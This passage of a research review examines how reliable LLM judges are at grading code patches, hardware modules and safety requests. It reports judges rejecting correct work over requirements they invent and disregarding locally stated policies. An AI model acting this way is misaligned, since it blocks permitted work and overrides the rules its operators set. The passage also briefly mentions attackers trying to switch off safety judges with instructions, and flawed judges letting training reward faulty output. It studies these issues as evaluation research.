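Whether the longer prompt is worth using depends on how the result is used. Farrag estimates that, for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, the longer prompt adds about two false rejections and produces about nine fixes that pass the task's tests. A developer may well accept the extra rejections to get the fixes. An automated system that uses only the verdict gets the extra rejections with no benefit.

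### Giving the verdict before the reasoning

Weak reasoning may also cause false rejections. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this possibility on modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Twelve models each reviewed 114 correct and 114 buggy modules against written specifications. Mahmud confirmed the labels by simulation and removed six pairs in which the "buggy" module had failed only because of how the simulator worked.

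The 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, but 11 of them missed no more than 3.5% of the bugs. With the standard prompt, the model gave its verdict and then a short reason. Mahmud also tried a prompt that asked the model to trace the circuit step by step before deciding. The table gives results for five of the models.

| | Correct modules rejected, verdict first | Correct modules rejected, reasoning first | Bugs missed, verdict first | Bugs missed, reasoning first |
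|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 19.3% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 36.0% |

GPT-4.1 became more lenient, but its overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 86.0%. Llama's accuracy hardly changed because it made fewer false rejections but missed more bugs.

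Mahmud tested the order and the tracing instruction separately on three of the models that had improved, to find out which part of the new prompt helped. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points on average. Asking for step-by-step tracing after the verdict lowered it by about 1 point. Asking for the tracing before the verdict raised it by 13 points. Many of these models' false rejections therefore occurred because they gave a verdict before working through the circuit.

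This also helps explain Jin and Chen's results. They were surprised that asking for explanations made judges worse, since step-by-step reasoning usually helps. But their longer prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to inform it. The request may still have affected the verdict by suggesting that there was something to fix, though neither study tests this directly.

General standards still seem to cause some of the false rejections. Mahmud found that models invented requirements about timing, reset style and coding conventions, and objected to constructs that the language allows. In a breakdown of 86 false rejections by five models, 45 are in categories that include such demands, 38 mostly involve misunderstood language rules or specifications, and in three the model contradicted its own verdict. The first group also includes plain mistakes about timing, so such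 demands account for at most about half of the 86. GPT-4.1 mini produced 61 of them, so the proportions mostly describe that model.

Random variation explains little of the judges' errors. Mahmud ran three models five times on each module, and each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of modules. A majority vote didn't improve accuracy.

### A new policy and the same verdict

The most direct test of whether judges follow a stated rule comes from safety grading. Alloula, Licini and colleagues asked 13 judges whether user requests were safe under a written policy, then changed the policy and kept the requests the same (*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, 2026).

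The original policy covered five topics, including self-harm, sexual content and misinformation. It generally allowed neutral information and banned harmful content. One new policy classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified any mention of the five topics as unsafe, so the judge should have marked even a request for self-harm support resources as unsafe.

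On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Removing the original policy from the prompt had almost no effect on accuracy. The judges' default safety standards were already close to the original policy, so a test using only that policy couldn't have shown whether they were following it.

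The 5% and 15% are imperfect measures of how far the judges followed the new rules, because the judges had a balanced accuracy of only about 67% under the original policy. Some of their wrong verdicts would therefore have become right under a new policy without the judges changing them.

To check whether the judges simply couldn't follow unusual instructions, Alloula and colleagues wrote an absurd policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied it to texts about sport and other harmless topics with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then used the same policy on the multilingual requests. Some of these were harmful, but none mentioned a ball sport, so every request should have passed. Most judges managed this, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got between 15% and 45% of them wrong. These judges could follow an odd rule, but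 much less reliably when it conflicted with what they had learned about safety.

In another test, the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2". The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies. This is strong evidence that the word "unsafe" leads the judges to apply standards from their training. It isn't conclusive, because the neutral prompt also stated the correct category for each topic more explicitly, which may have made the policy easier to apply.

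Changing more verdicts also didn't always improve accuracy. Across three datasets and the two new policies, the neutral labels gave higher balanced accuracy in eight of ten comparisons. In one of the other two, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the level of guessing.

The judges used new facts more readily than new rules. On a second dataset of 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe requests a judge catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.) Irrelevant explanations had little effect. On the multilingual requests, relevant explanations did not consistently help, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms.

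The tested models date from 2024 to early 2026, and the prompt told them to answer without explaining. Mahmud's results suggest that some might have followed the policy better if they had reasoned first. Some resistance to new policies may also be deliberate, because developers don't want an attacker to switch off a safety judge with an instruction. That resistance is sensible in a general filter, but it is a problem for a team that needs to enforce its own policy.

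### Cues that shouldn't matter

Judges that barely respond to a new rule can still respond to irrelevant parts of a prompt. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had judges choose the better of two pieces of code, then added cues to the prompt without changing the code. The 12 cues included appeals to authority, remarks about length, distracting text and suggestions that one answer was a refined version.

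Several of these cues pushed judges towards one answer, which raised accuracy when that answer was the better one and lowered it, often sharply, when it wasn't. The largest change for a GPT-based judge was with a distraction, which lowered its accuracy at comparing software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which redundant code swayed judges even though it didn't change what the program did.

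Rewording a prompt doesn't always matter this much. When Alloula and colleagues tried three neutral rewordings of their safety prompt, most judges' accuracy stayed about the same. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that a cue favouring an answer is a bigger risk than ordinary rewording.

A judge's general standards may also include a preference for work like its own. Mahmud had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 check whether other models' explanations had identified the real bug, without saying which model had written each one. Both were more favourable to explanations from their own model family, by up to 9 percentage points in Claude's case. If a team's coding agent and judge come from the same family, both may favour the same style, and the judge may not flag code that departs from the project's own style.

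### Tidy code that breaks a local rule

The safety study provides the clearest evidence of false acceptances, such as a judge passing neutral information about a topic when the local policy bans every mention of it. There is little equivalent evidence for code.

Judges rarely accepted buggy programs in the newer studies. The acceptance rate was about 1% for Farrag's six models and no more than 3.5% for 11 of Mahmud's 12. But nearly all of those bugs made the program do the wrong thing, which is a fault by any standard, so the low rates don't show how often a judge would accept working code that breaks a rule specific to one project.

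One of Mahmud's modules comes close to such a case. The specification required all the circuit's sequential logic, the part that stores values between steps, to change only when the clock signal rises. The module broke this rule because it could also reset immediately, without waiting for the clock, as many circuits do. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the module, and this was the only bug it missed under the standard prompt. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 correctly rejected it but didn't mention the reset. They objected to a different line, which the language allows, so the general standard they applied was wrong.

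A better test for code would copy the design of the safety study. Researchers could give a judge the same commit message with Django's rule on issue numbers and then with Flask's opposite rule, and count how often the verdict changes as it should. They could repeat the test with a rule that no project uses, to distinguish a judge that can't apply the rule from one that defaults to the usual practice.

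## Giving the judge the context it needs

A judge can apply Django's rule on issue numbers only if someone gives it the rule or a way to find it. A team can supply such context in four main ways. It can show the judge a solution people have already accepted, write a rubric for the task, let the judge search the codebase, or check some requirements with ordinary code instead. Most systems that researchers have tested combine at least two of these.

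### A solution that people have accepted

A reference solution that already exists is easy to supply, since it only makes the prompt longer. It can also make a large difference, as Meta found when it ran its judge without the reference patch.

Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, measured how reliable such a judge is. A merge conflict occurs when two programmers change the same lines in separate copies of a project, and resolving it means deciding how to combine the changes. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the conflict, a proposed resolution and the developer's own resolution, and decided whether the proposal was an acceptable match in meaning. Shen first tested the judge on 292 resolutions that came from five older merging tools and that people had already labelled as acceptable or not.

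The judge accepted 117 of the 181 acceptable resolutions and none of the 111 unacceptable ones. Its precision, the share of accepted items that were acceptable, was therefore 100%. Its recall, the share of acceptable items that it accepted, was 64.6%. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82 and its kappa was 0.58. The judge's true precision may be slightly below 100%, because a judge that wrongly accepts 2% of unacceptable resolutions would still have about a one-in-ten chance of rejecting all 111.

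Shen attributes the false rejections partly to acceptable resolutions that differed from the developer's. In a conflict from the MyBatis project, for example, the developer kept one side's changes, while two language models each merged both sides reasonably. Shen recorded both merges as misses. Other rejections may come from a flaw in the data, since some of the recorded texts covered different stretches of code, with 2 lines from the developer and 24 from the tool in one case.

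Shen then used the judge on 132 resolutions by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and ran a separate program to check whether each one left a structurally valid Java file. Five failed, three because the program couldn't parse the code and two because the code declared something twice. The judge had accepted four of the five.

Shen calls the models' success rates lower bounds because the judge had made no false acceptances in the first test. But the judge accepted four of the broken files, which weakens that claim. At least three of the four were for genuine conflicts, so the combined success rate on those conflicts falls from 56 of 96 to at most 53 of 96. The judge may have had little chance of noticing the faults, though, because its prompt contained the conflict but not the whole file, and a duplicate declaration can't be recognized without the original.

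### A rubric that developers have revised

A rubric replaces the single solution with a list of what any solution must do. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics at Google on bugs found by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for faults such as reading memory that was never set.

Gemini 2.5 Pro read each bug report and the real fix, then drafted a rubric with the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. One developer edited the draft and another checked the edits. The same model could then judge any number of patches for that bug, using the bug report and the finished rubric.

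Developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting things. They removed needless demands from 31 drafts, such as a requirement that changes be minimal. In 10 drafts they loosened requirements that were too close to the real fix, and in 9 they corrected errors or invented facts. Only three drafts needed additions. The main burden of this method is the time it takes developers, which Shi and colleagues did not measure.

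To test the judge, three people used the revised rubrics to label 115 patches for 48 bugs. Every patch passed the test that had exposed the bug. The raters were unanimous on 81 patches and settled the other 34 by discussion. The judge's kappa with the final labels was 0.57 on all 115 patches and 0.75 on the 81 unanimous ones. Individual raters had an average kappa of 0.76 on the full set, but they had an advantage because they had helped decide the final labels.

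The judge disagreed with the final labels on 25 patches. It overlooked a requirement in 10 cases and differed over unnecessary changes in 9, and the rubric was unclear in the other 6. The human raters had disagreed with one another for much the same reasons. Of the 25 errors, 22 were false acceptances, and the raters had also disagreed on 14 of those patches.

Shi and colleagues then tried giving the judge other kinds of help. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

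| What the judge had | Valid patches accepted | Invalid patches accepted | Kappa, all 115 | Kappa, unanimous 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised rubric | 41 of 44 | 22 of 71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Unrevised rubric | 29 of 44 | 19 of 71 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Unrevised rubric, no template | 36 of 44 | 35 of 71 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Real fix only | 37 of 44 | 29 of 71 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Revising the rubrics helped because the judge then accepted 12 more valid patches. It also accepted three more invalid ones, so the rise in precision from 0.60 to 0.65 came entirely from the extra valid patches. The rise therefore doesn't support Shi and colleagues' inference that the revisions also removed errors that had led the judge to accept invalid patches.

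The table also shows that a reference isn't always stricter than a rubric. The judge accepted more valid patches when given only the real fix than when given the unrevised rubric, probably because that rubric had turned details of the fix into requirements.

This comparison favours the revised rubrics, because the raters had used them to produce the labels. If a rubric left out a requirement, the raters and the judge could both miss it and still agree perfectly. But a shared rubric does settle questions on which competent people differ. In an earlier trial on 52 patches, three people who wrote their own rubrics had a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.31, while three new raters who shared rubrics reached 0.66.

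Even a revised rubric can include a requirement that doesn't apply to every fix. On a larger set of patches, the judge rejected five for supposed compilation errors, although all five had run and passed the test. Shi and colleagues traced the mistake to a rubric that required adding a dependency, which was necessary only if the fix used a particular file.

### A rubric written from the codebase

A new task has no known fix from which to draft a rubric. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, got around this by having an agent explore the codebase and write the rubric from what it found. They used these rubrics to choose the best of 16 patches for each task. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted the method at the company Faros AI to measure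 how far a patch meets a task's requirements. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the problem report and a copy of the codebase from just before the real change, without the project's history.
2. It explores the code and writes criteria with weights of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). The criteria cover which parts of the code change, whether the patch does what the report asks, whether it causes collateral damage, and how the program should behave when it runs.
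3. GPT-5.4 receives the problem report, the patch and the criteria, but not the weights or the codebase. It marks each criterion as met or unmet.
4. The patch's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

In symbols, the score is

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. If a rubric had one criterion of each weight and a patch missed only the least important, it would score (3 + 2) / 6, or 0.83.

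The target length for a rubric is 8 criteria plus one for every 12 lines in the real change, up to 60 criteria. The line count is the only information the agent gets about the real solution. A team with a new task would need another way to set the length. A rubric cost about $0.25 and each judgment about half a cent, so the method is most economical when a team scores many patches for the same task.

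Gerek and colleagues compared the scores with test results for 7,291 patches, which fifteen systems had submitted for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For 400 of the tasks, some patches passed the tests and others failed. The within-task AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher score than a randomly chosen failing patch from the same task, counting a tie as half. An uninformative score would give 0.5. The average here was 0.826. The scores ranked every passing patch above every failing one on 27% of the tasks, and did no better than chance on 9%.

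This is good enough to help choose between patches, but not to accept or reject them individually. Almost 18% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch. The scores were also least informative for the strongest systems. Passing patches outscored failing ones by 0.48 for the weakest system, but by only 0.06 for the strongest.

Some of the high-scoring failures may have been good patches. In one Django task, nine patches scored 1.0 but failed because the tests required the exact text "0-0-0", which did not appear in the problem report.

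The method looked better for comparing whole systems. Gerek and colleagues ranked the fifteen systems by the average score of their failing patches only, because including the passing ones would mostly have repeated the test results. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the share of tasks each system solved, so better systems evidently came closer to a solution even when they failed. But a good ranking doesn't mean the individual verdicts are right, as with the trivia judges Thakur and colleagues tested.

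The choice of criteria affected the scores more than the judge's randomness did. Repeated judgments with the same rubric had a correlation of 0.985. When the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average. Scores from different rubrics therefore can't be compared directly.

### What the rubric scores leave open

A score of 0.8 doesn't mean a patch is 80% finished or has an 80% chance of passing the tests. Test results can show whether the scores rank the patches correctly, but not whether the distances between scores are right. The validation also doesn't establish how often the agent left out a requirement or the judge marked one wrongly. All the tasks were in Python, most involved small changes, and only one model wrote the rubrics and one judged the patches.

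The rubrics may also be biased towards the original fix, even though the agent never saw it. The AUROC was 0.872 for passing patches that resembled the original fix, but 0.763 for those written differently. The agent may have remembered some fixes from training, or it may have reached the same approach as the original developer by studying the codebase. Replacing the reference with a rubric therefore reduces the risk of penalising valid alternatives but doesn't remove it.

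On another Django task, grading with a rubric identified a real fault in a patch but made the patch look worse than it was. The patch was meant to stop Django from using a default sort order when grouping database records, but it also dropped sort orders that the programmer had explicitly requested. It passed the tests, but the judge correctly marked the rubric's criterion about explicit ordering as unmet. The patch scored only 0.083, mostly because of other criteria. Some of these required the same mechanism as the real fix, and for others the judge marked behaviour as lost when the patch had kept it.

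Raghavendra and colleagues examined such disagreements more broadly. When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, 54% of the failed criteria reflected a substantive issue, such as a missed cause. The other 46% were of little use, for example because they were redundant or required one particular fix. GPT-5 both graded the patches and classified the failed criteria, so an independent check by people could give a different split.

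There is less evidence about conventions, because the tests used for validation rarely measure them. Gerek and colleagues' prompt also gives extras such as changelog entries the lowest weight, 1. With ten criteria of average weight 2, a patch to Jinja that lacked only the required changelog entry would score 0.95. A project that insists on the entry would have to check for it as a separate condition.

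### Whether reading the codebase helps

Raghavendra and colleagues compared rubrics written with and without access to the codebase, which Gerek and colleagues did not do. For the rubrics without access, they had the same model write from the problem report alone, then used the results to choose among the same patches. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the chosen patch for each of the two models that wrote patches.

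| How the patch was chosen from 16 | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a solution written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge with only the problem report and patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written without the codebase | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Rubric written from the codebase | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

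Reading the codebase raised the share of tasks where the chosen patch passed the tests by 4.0 points for one model and 1.4 for the other, or about 20 and 7 tasks out of 500. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a summary on Scale AI's website, calls reading the codebase "not optional". That is too strong for these results, since each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points and the smaller gain could easily be chance. But the results cover only whether patches passed the tests, and reading the codebase could help more in judging whether a patch follows the project's conventions.

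After searching one codebase, the agent wrote a criterion requiring a `visit_Compare` method in a class called `EvaluateFalseTransformer`. Without access to the codebase, it required a patch that "targets code paths handling relational operators". The first criterion is far easier for a judge to check, but a correct fix made somewhere else would fail it.

A judge can also search the codebase while grading. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested this on 200 patches, half of them correct. The judge had to decide whether each patch would give the same test results as the reference patch. When it searched, it could read the project's code and tests but not run them.

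| What the judge could do | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the problem report and patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Also read the full files that the patches changed | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Search the codebase | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Search the codebase and fill in a reasoning template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Searching alone gave Opus only two more correct verdicts out of 200, one fewer than giving it the changed files. Sonnet gained nine. The template made a bigger difference. It required the judge to state what each patch changed and trace what would happen in each test before reaching a conclusion. It also increased the number of steps from about 20 to about 40.

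In one case, two patches were meant to fix how Django writes two-digit years. One called `format(...)`, which a judge without the template took to be Python's built-in function. But Django defines its own `format` in the same file, and that function takes a date instead of a number, so the patch would crash. With the template, the judge looked up the definition and found the fault, which required no context beyond that file.

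The study didn't test the template on a judge without access, so it can't show whether the template and access depend on each other. But in a smaller experiment on locating bugs, the template helped both when a model received all the relevant code at once and when it had to search. The judges in the main test had a reference patch, and searching might help more without one. Even with the template, they sometimes guessed how an outside library behaved, or noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it.

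*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model specifically for this kind of judging. The model writes two to four questions about a patch, sends agents to search the codebase for answers, and then gives a verdict. Its AUROC was 0.81 on patches for SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4 without this training. On a second benchmark, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best model without this training. The improvement combines the effects of searching and of training on 3,700 problem reports, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

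More context can also make a model's work worse. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) had eight models review 350 pull requests. With only the code changes, they found 15% to 31% of the issues that people had raised. When they also received file contents, they found far fewer of the issues that depended on context. All eight did better with a 2,000-token prompt containing a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt containing more background. These results are consistent with models losing focus in long prompts. But both prompts were short by current standards, so the kind of material and its arrangement may matter more than the length.

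Other work on code review suggests that the relevance of the context matters most. *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that adding poorly matched search results to the code changes gave a reviewer almost no help, and favours agents that look up context as they need it. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), removing well-chosen context from a system for reviewing Go programs lowered one measure of quality by about 3 points. These studies tested how well models write review comments, not how well they grade, but a judge that has to find faults in a patch may well need relevant context too.

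### Criteria that leave little to interpret

Judges agree with people most closely when each criterion covers one specific thing. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 284 tasks in which coding agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests or refactor code (reorganise it without changing what it does). Software engineers wrote the criteria. Three other experts reviewed them, and the researchers removed any that at least two of these experts found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

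The judge grades one criterion at a time, which avoids the losses that Peng and colleagues found when one prompt contained several criteria. It is also instructed not to consider whether the required behaviour is desirable. This should discourage it from substituting its own standards, though the researchers did not test the instruction separately.

On 200 gradings, agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5. When Opus graded another 510 items five times each, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. But as in RuVerBench, people had already removed many of the items on which raters would have disagreed, and the figures don't measure whether the list of criteria is complete.

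Small errors on single criteria can also add up to large errors on whole tasks. In SWE Atlas, an answer passes only if it meets every mandatory criterion. Suppose a task has 15 such criteria, and the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each one that an answer meets. The judge would then pass only about 74% of perfect answers (0.98¹⁵). A weighted average like the one Gerek and colleagues used is less sensitive to a single judging mistake, but a patch with a serious fault can still score well by meeting the other criteria.

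The criteria caught problems that tests missed. On refactoring tasks, agents passed the regression tests 60% to 80% of the time, but their pass rates on the mandatory criteria were roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower. They often left old code in place or reorganised only part of what the task required. Some criteria for test writing cover conventions. Agents did worse on local conventions, such as reusing the helper functions in the same module, than on those that applied to the whole test suite, but neither kind affects whether a task counts as passed.

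### Checks that need no judge

Ordinary programs can check more than written conventions. Shen's structural check caught four broken files that the judge had accepted. In a similar case from Gerek and colleagues, a patch to Astropy scored 0.943 even though a malformed line stopped the program from loading. A syntax checker can find that kind of error in any Python project without the project's full test environment.

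Other checks take more work to set up. For tasks in which an agent writes tests, SWE Atlas runs the tests once on the working code and once after replacing the function under test with an empty version. Good tests should pass the first time and fail the second. In one task, the empty version returned 0, and GPT-5.4 had written a test for a case in which 0 was the correct result, so the test passed on the broken code too. A judge that only read the test could easily have approved it, since everything the test checked was true.

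Programs can also be wrong, as the faulty checkers in SWE-CC show, and each one covers only what its author thought to test. Shen's check confirms that a Java file has valid syntax and no duplicate declarations, but a file that passes may still not compile.

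## Deciding whether a judge can be trusted for a given use

Better context, rubrics and coded checks can all improve a judge, but a team still has to decide whether the judge is good enough for its purpose. A sensible order for that decision is:

1. Name the use and what each type of error would cost.
2. Check that a qualified person with only the judge's view could give the right verdict.
3. Collect labels from the people whose standard counts.
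4. Measure false acceptances and false rejections separately for each property.
5. Recheck when the judge, the system it grades or the rules change.

The order saves work. There is little point in labelling hundreds of chatbot replies if the judge's prompt leaves out the shop's return policy.

### What the verdicts are for

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that teams use judges to compare models, supply rewards in training and filter training data. Teams also use them to estimate pass rates and block bad outputs. A judge used to rank systems can make many errors, as long as it makes them equally often on every system. Estimating a pass rate requires knowing how often the judge passes bad outputs and how often it fails good ones. Blocking bad outputs depends on each verdict being correct.

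Suppose a judge passes 95% of good patches and blocks 60% of bad ones, and 15% of patches are bad. Out of 1,000 patches, it blocks 90 of the 150 bad ones and about 43 of the 850 good ones. Bad patches make up about 7% of those that pass, down from 15% before judging, and about a third of the blocked patches are good.

Let r be the share of good items the judge passes, s the share of bad items it catches, and b the share of all items that are bad. Using the judge is better than having no check if

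cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection > (1 − r)(1 − b) / (s·b)

Here the right-hand side is about 0.47, so the judge is worth using if accepting a bad patch does more than about half as much harm as blocking a good one. Most projects would easily meet that condition, but a project that already has human reviewers should compare the judge with them instead.

A judge can also be good enough to reject patches but not to accept them. With revised rubrics, the Google judge that Shi and colleagues tested was wrong on only 3 of the 52 patches it rejected, but on 22 of the 63 it passed. Reviewers could have skipped the patches it rejected, almost half of the total, but would still have had to review the rest.

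The riskiest use of a judge is to supply training rewards, because training favours whatever the judge passes. Error rates measured on today's outputs may therefore not hold for later ones. If a judge passes 95% of good patches and catches 20% of patches that break a convention, breaking the convention lowers the chance of a reward only from 95% to 80%, so training would do little to discourage it.

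### Testing the judge's view on a person

A team can give a qualified person the judge's exact prompt for a few dozen items and ask for a verdict of "pass", "fail" or "can't tell" on each. The team then shows the person the material left out of the prompt and asks again. If a verdict changes, the added material contains something the judge needs.

The tester should either be new to the project or have to point to the evidence in the prompt. A Django maintainer would reject the `assertTrue` patch even if the prompt left out the rule, because the maintainer already knows it. The tester also needs more than the five minutes per patch that Meta's engineers had.

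Even if none of 30 sampled items lacks the necessary evidence, some doubt remains. If one item in ten lacked it, a random sample of 30 would still contain no such item about 4% of the time.

### Who should label, and how many items

The maintainers set the standard for a patch, and the people who wrote or enforce a safety policy set the standard for that policy. If these people disagree even with the full context, the team should report their kappa and consider letting them mark every verdict they would accept.

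Labels from another model are a poor substitute for human labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so the agreement figures mostly compare one model with another. The paper acknowledges this as a real weakness. A panel of models doesn't solve the problem either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that judges share training data, designs and prompt templates, and therefore some of their errors, so counting their votes as independent overstates the evidence.

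The team should also keep these labelled items apart from any it uses to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge will fit the labelled items better than it fits new ones, and its measured error rate will be too low. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compares even informal adjustments on the labelled items to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one looks significant.

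The number of bad items usually limits what a team can learn. Meta's test set of 85 patches contained only 13 failures. If a judge catches 8 of 13, its catch rate is 62%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 82%. If it catches 62 of 100, the interval is about 52% to 71%. Both come from the Wilson formula,

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of bad items and z is 1.96. If 15% of patches are bad, a team has to label about 670 random patches to find 100 bad ones.

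A team can save time by labeling only the patches the judge rejected, but it will then never find a false acceptance. Collecting bad patches from past reviews is also quicker, but those patches contain only faults that somebody noticed, which may be easier to catch than the rest.

A single catch rate can also hide large differences between types of fault. A judge that catches 60% of faults overall may catch 80% of functional bugs but only 20% of breaches of convention, if bugs make up two-thirds of the faults. The catch rate also depends on how difficult the items are. Shi and colleagues' judge caught 38 of the 46 bad patches on which all three people had initially agreed, but only 11 of the 25 on which they had not. Removing disputed patches from a test set would therefore make the judge look much more reliable than it is.

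### Correcting a pass rate

Once a team has measured r and s, it can correct the share of outputs that the judge passes. Let a be the true share of acceptable outputs. The judge passes a share r of these, and wrongly passes a share 1 − s of the others, so

observed = r·a + (1 − s)(1 − a)

Solving for a gives

a = (observed + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

If the judge passes 80% of an agent's patches, with r = 0.95 and s = 0.60, the estimate is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to model-based judges.

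The denominator is Youden's J, so a weak judge magnifies every error in the inputs. If the team had measured s on only 13 bad patches, its range of 36% to 82% would put the corrected pass rate between about 52% and 81%. With 100 bad patches, the corrected pass rate would be between about 68% and 77%.

Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate as

[observed·(1 − observed)/n + (1 − a)²·s(1 − s)/m₀ + a²·r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

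where n is the number of outputs the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs that people labelled. Only the first term shrinks when the judge grades more outputs, so a million cheap verdicts can't make up for a small labelled set. The formula also shows how best to divide the labelling. For this judge, 100 labels give the most precise estimate when about 46 are on bad patches, while a random 100 would include only about 27.

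If the labelled patches are a random sample of the agent's work, though, the team can estimate the pass rate from the human labels alone. With 100 labels, the standard error would be about 4.5 percentage points. The correction based on the same labels would have a standard error of at least 5.7 points, so adding this judge would make the estimate less precise.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is better than human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be at least about 85% accurate on both. None of the seven judges they checked against this condition met it on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction is more useful when the labels come from an older or specially chosen set with a different share of bad outputs, because a simple average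 of those labels would be wrong. It still assumes that r and s are the same in both sets.

### When one correction reverses the order

That assumption can fail badly in a comparison of two agents. Suppose 60% of agent A's patches are acceptable, and the judge catches 80% of its faults. Only 50% of agent B's are acceptable, but its faults are breaches of convention, and the judge catches just 20% of them. With r = 0.95 for both, the judge passes

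A: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 65%

B: 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 87.5%

The worse agent looks far better. If the team labels 100 patches from each agent and pools them, it can expect 90 bad patches and can expect the judge to catch 42 of them. The pooled s, the share of bad patches caught, is about 47%.

| | Truly acceptable | Judge's pass rate | Pooled correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
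| Agent A | 60% | 65% | 28% | 60% |
| Agent B | 50% | 87.5% | 82% | 50% |

The pooled correction makes the error worse. It uses the same r and s for both agents, so the corrected rate always rises with the observed rate and the agents stay in the wrong order. It also divides the gap between them by the pooled J, which turns a false lead of 22.5 points into one of 54.

Separate corrections work if the team knows each agent's rates exactly. But J is only 0.15 for B. If the team measured B's s as 25% instead of 20%, B's corrected rate would be 62.5%, and B would again rank ahead.

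Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of reversal in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Gemma 3 was truly ahead by 4.8 points. The raw verdicts of two judges put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. One shared correction widened the apparent deficit to 33 and 22 points, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers, with a J of 0.38 and 0.53, compared with 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's.

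Separate corrections gave intervals about 100 points wide or more, too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, and weakening the claim when J is low or the difference is large. But passing these checks doesn't guarantee that the shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 9 and 6 points.

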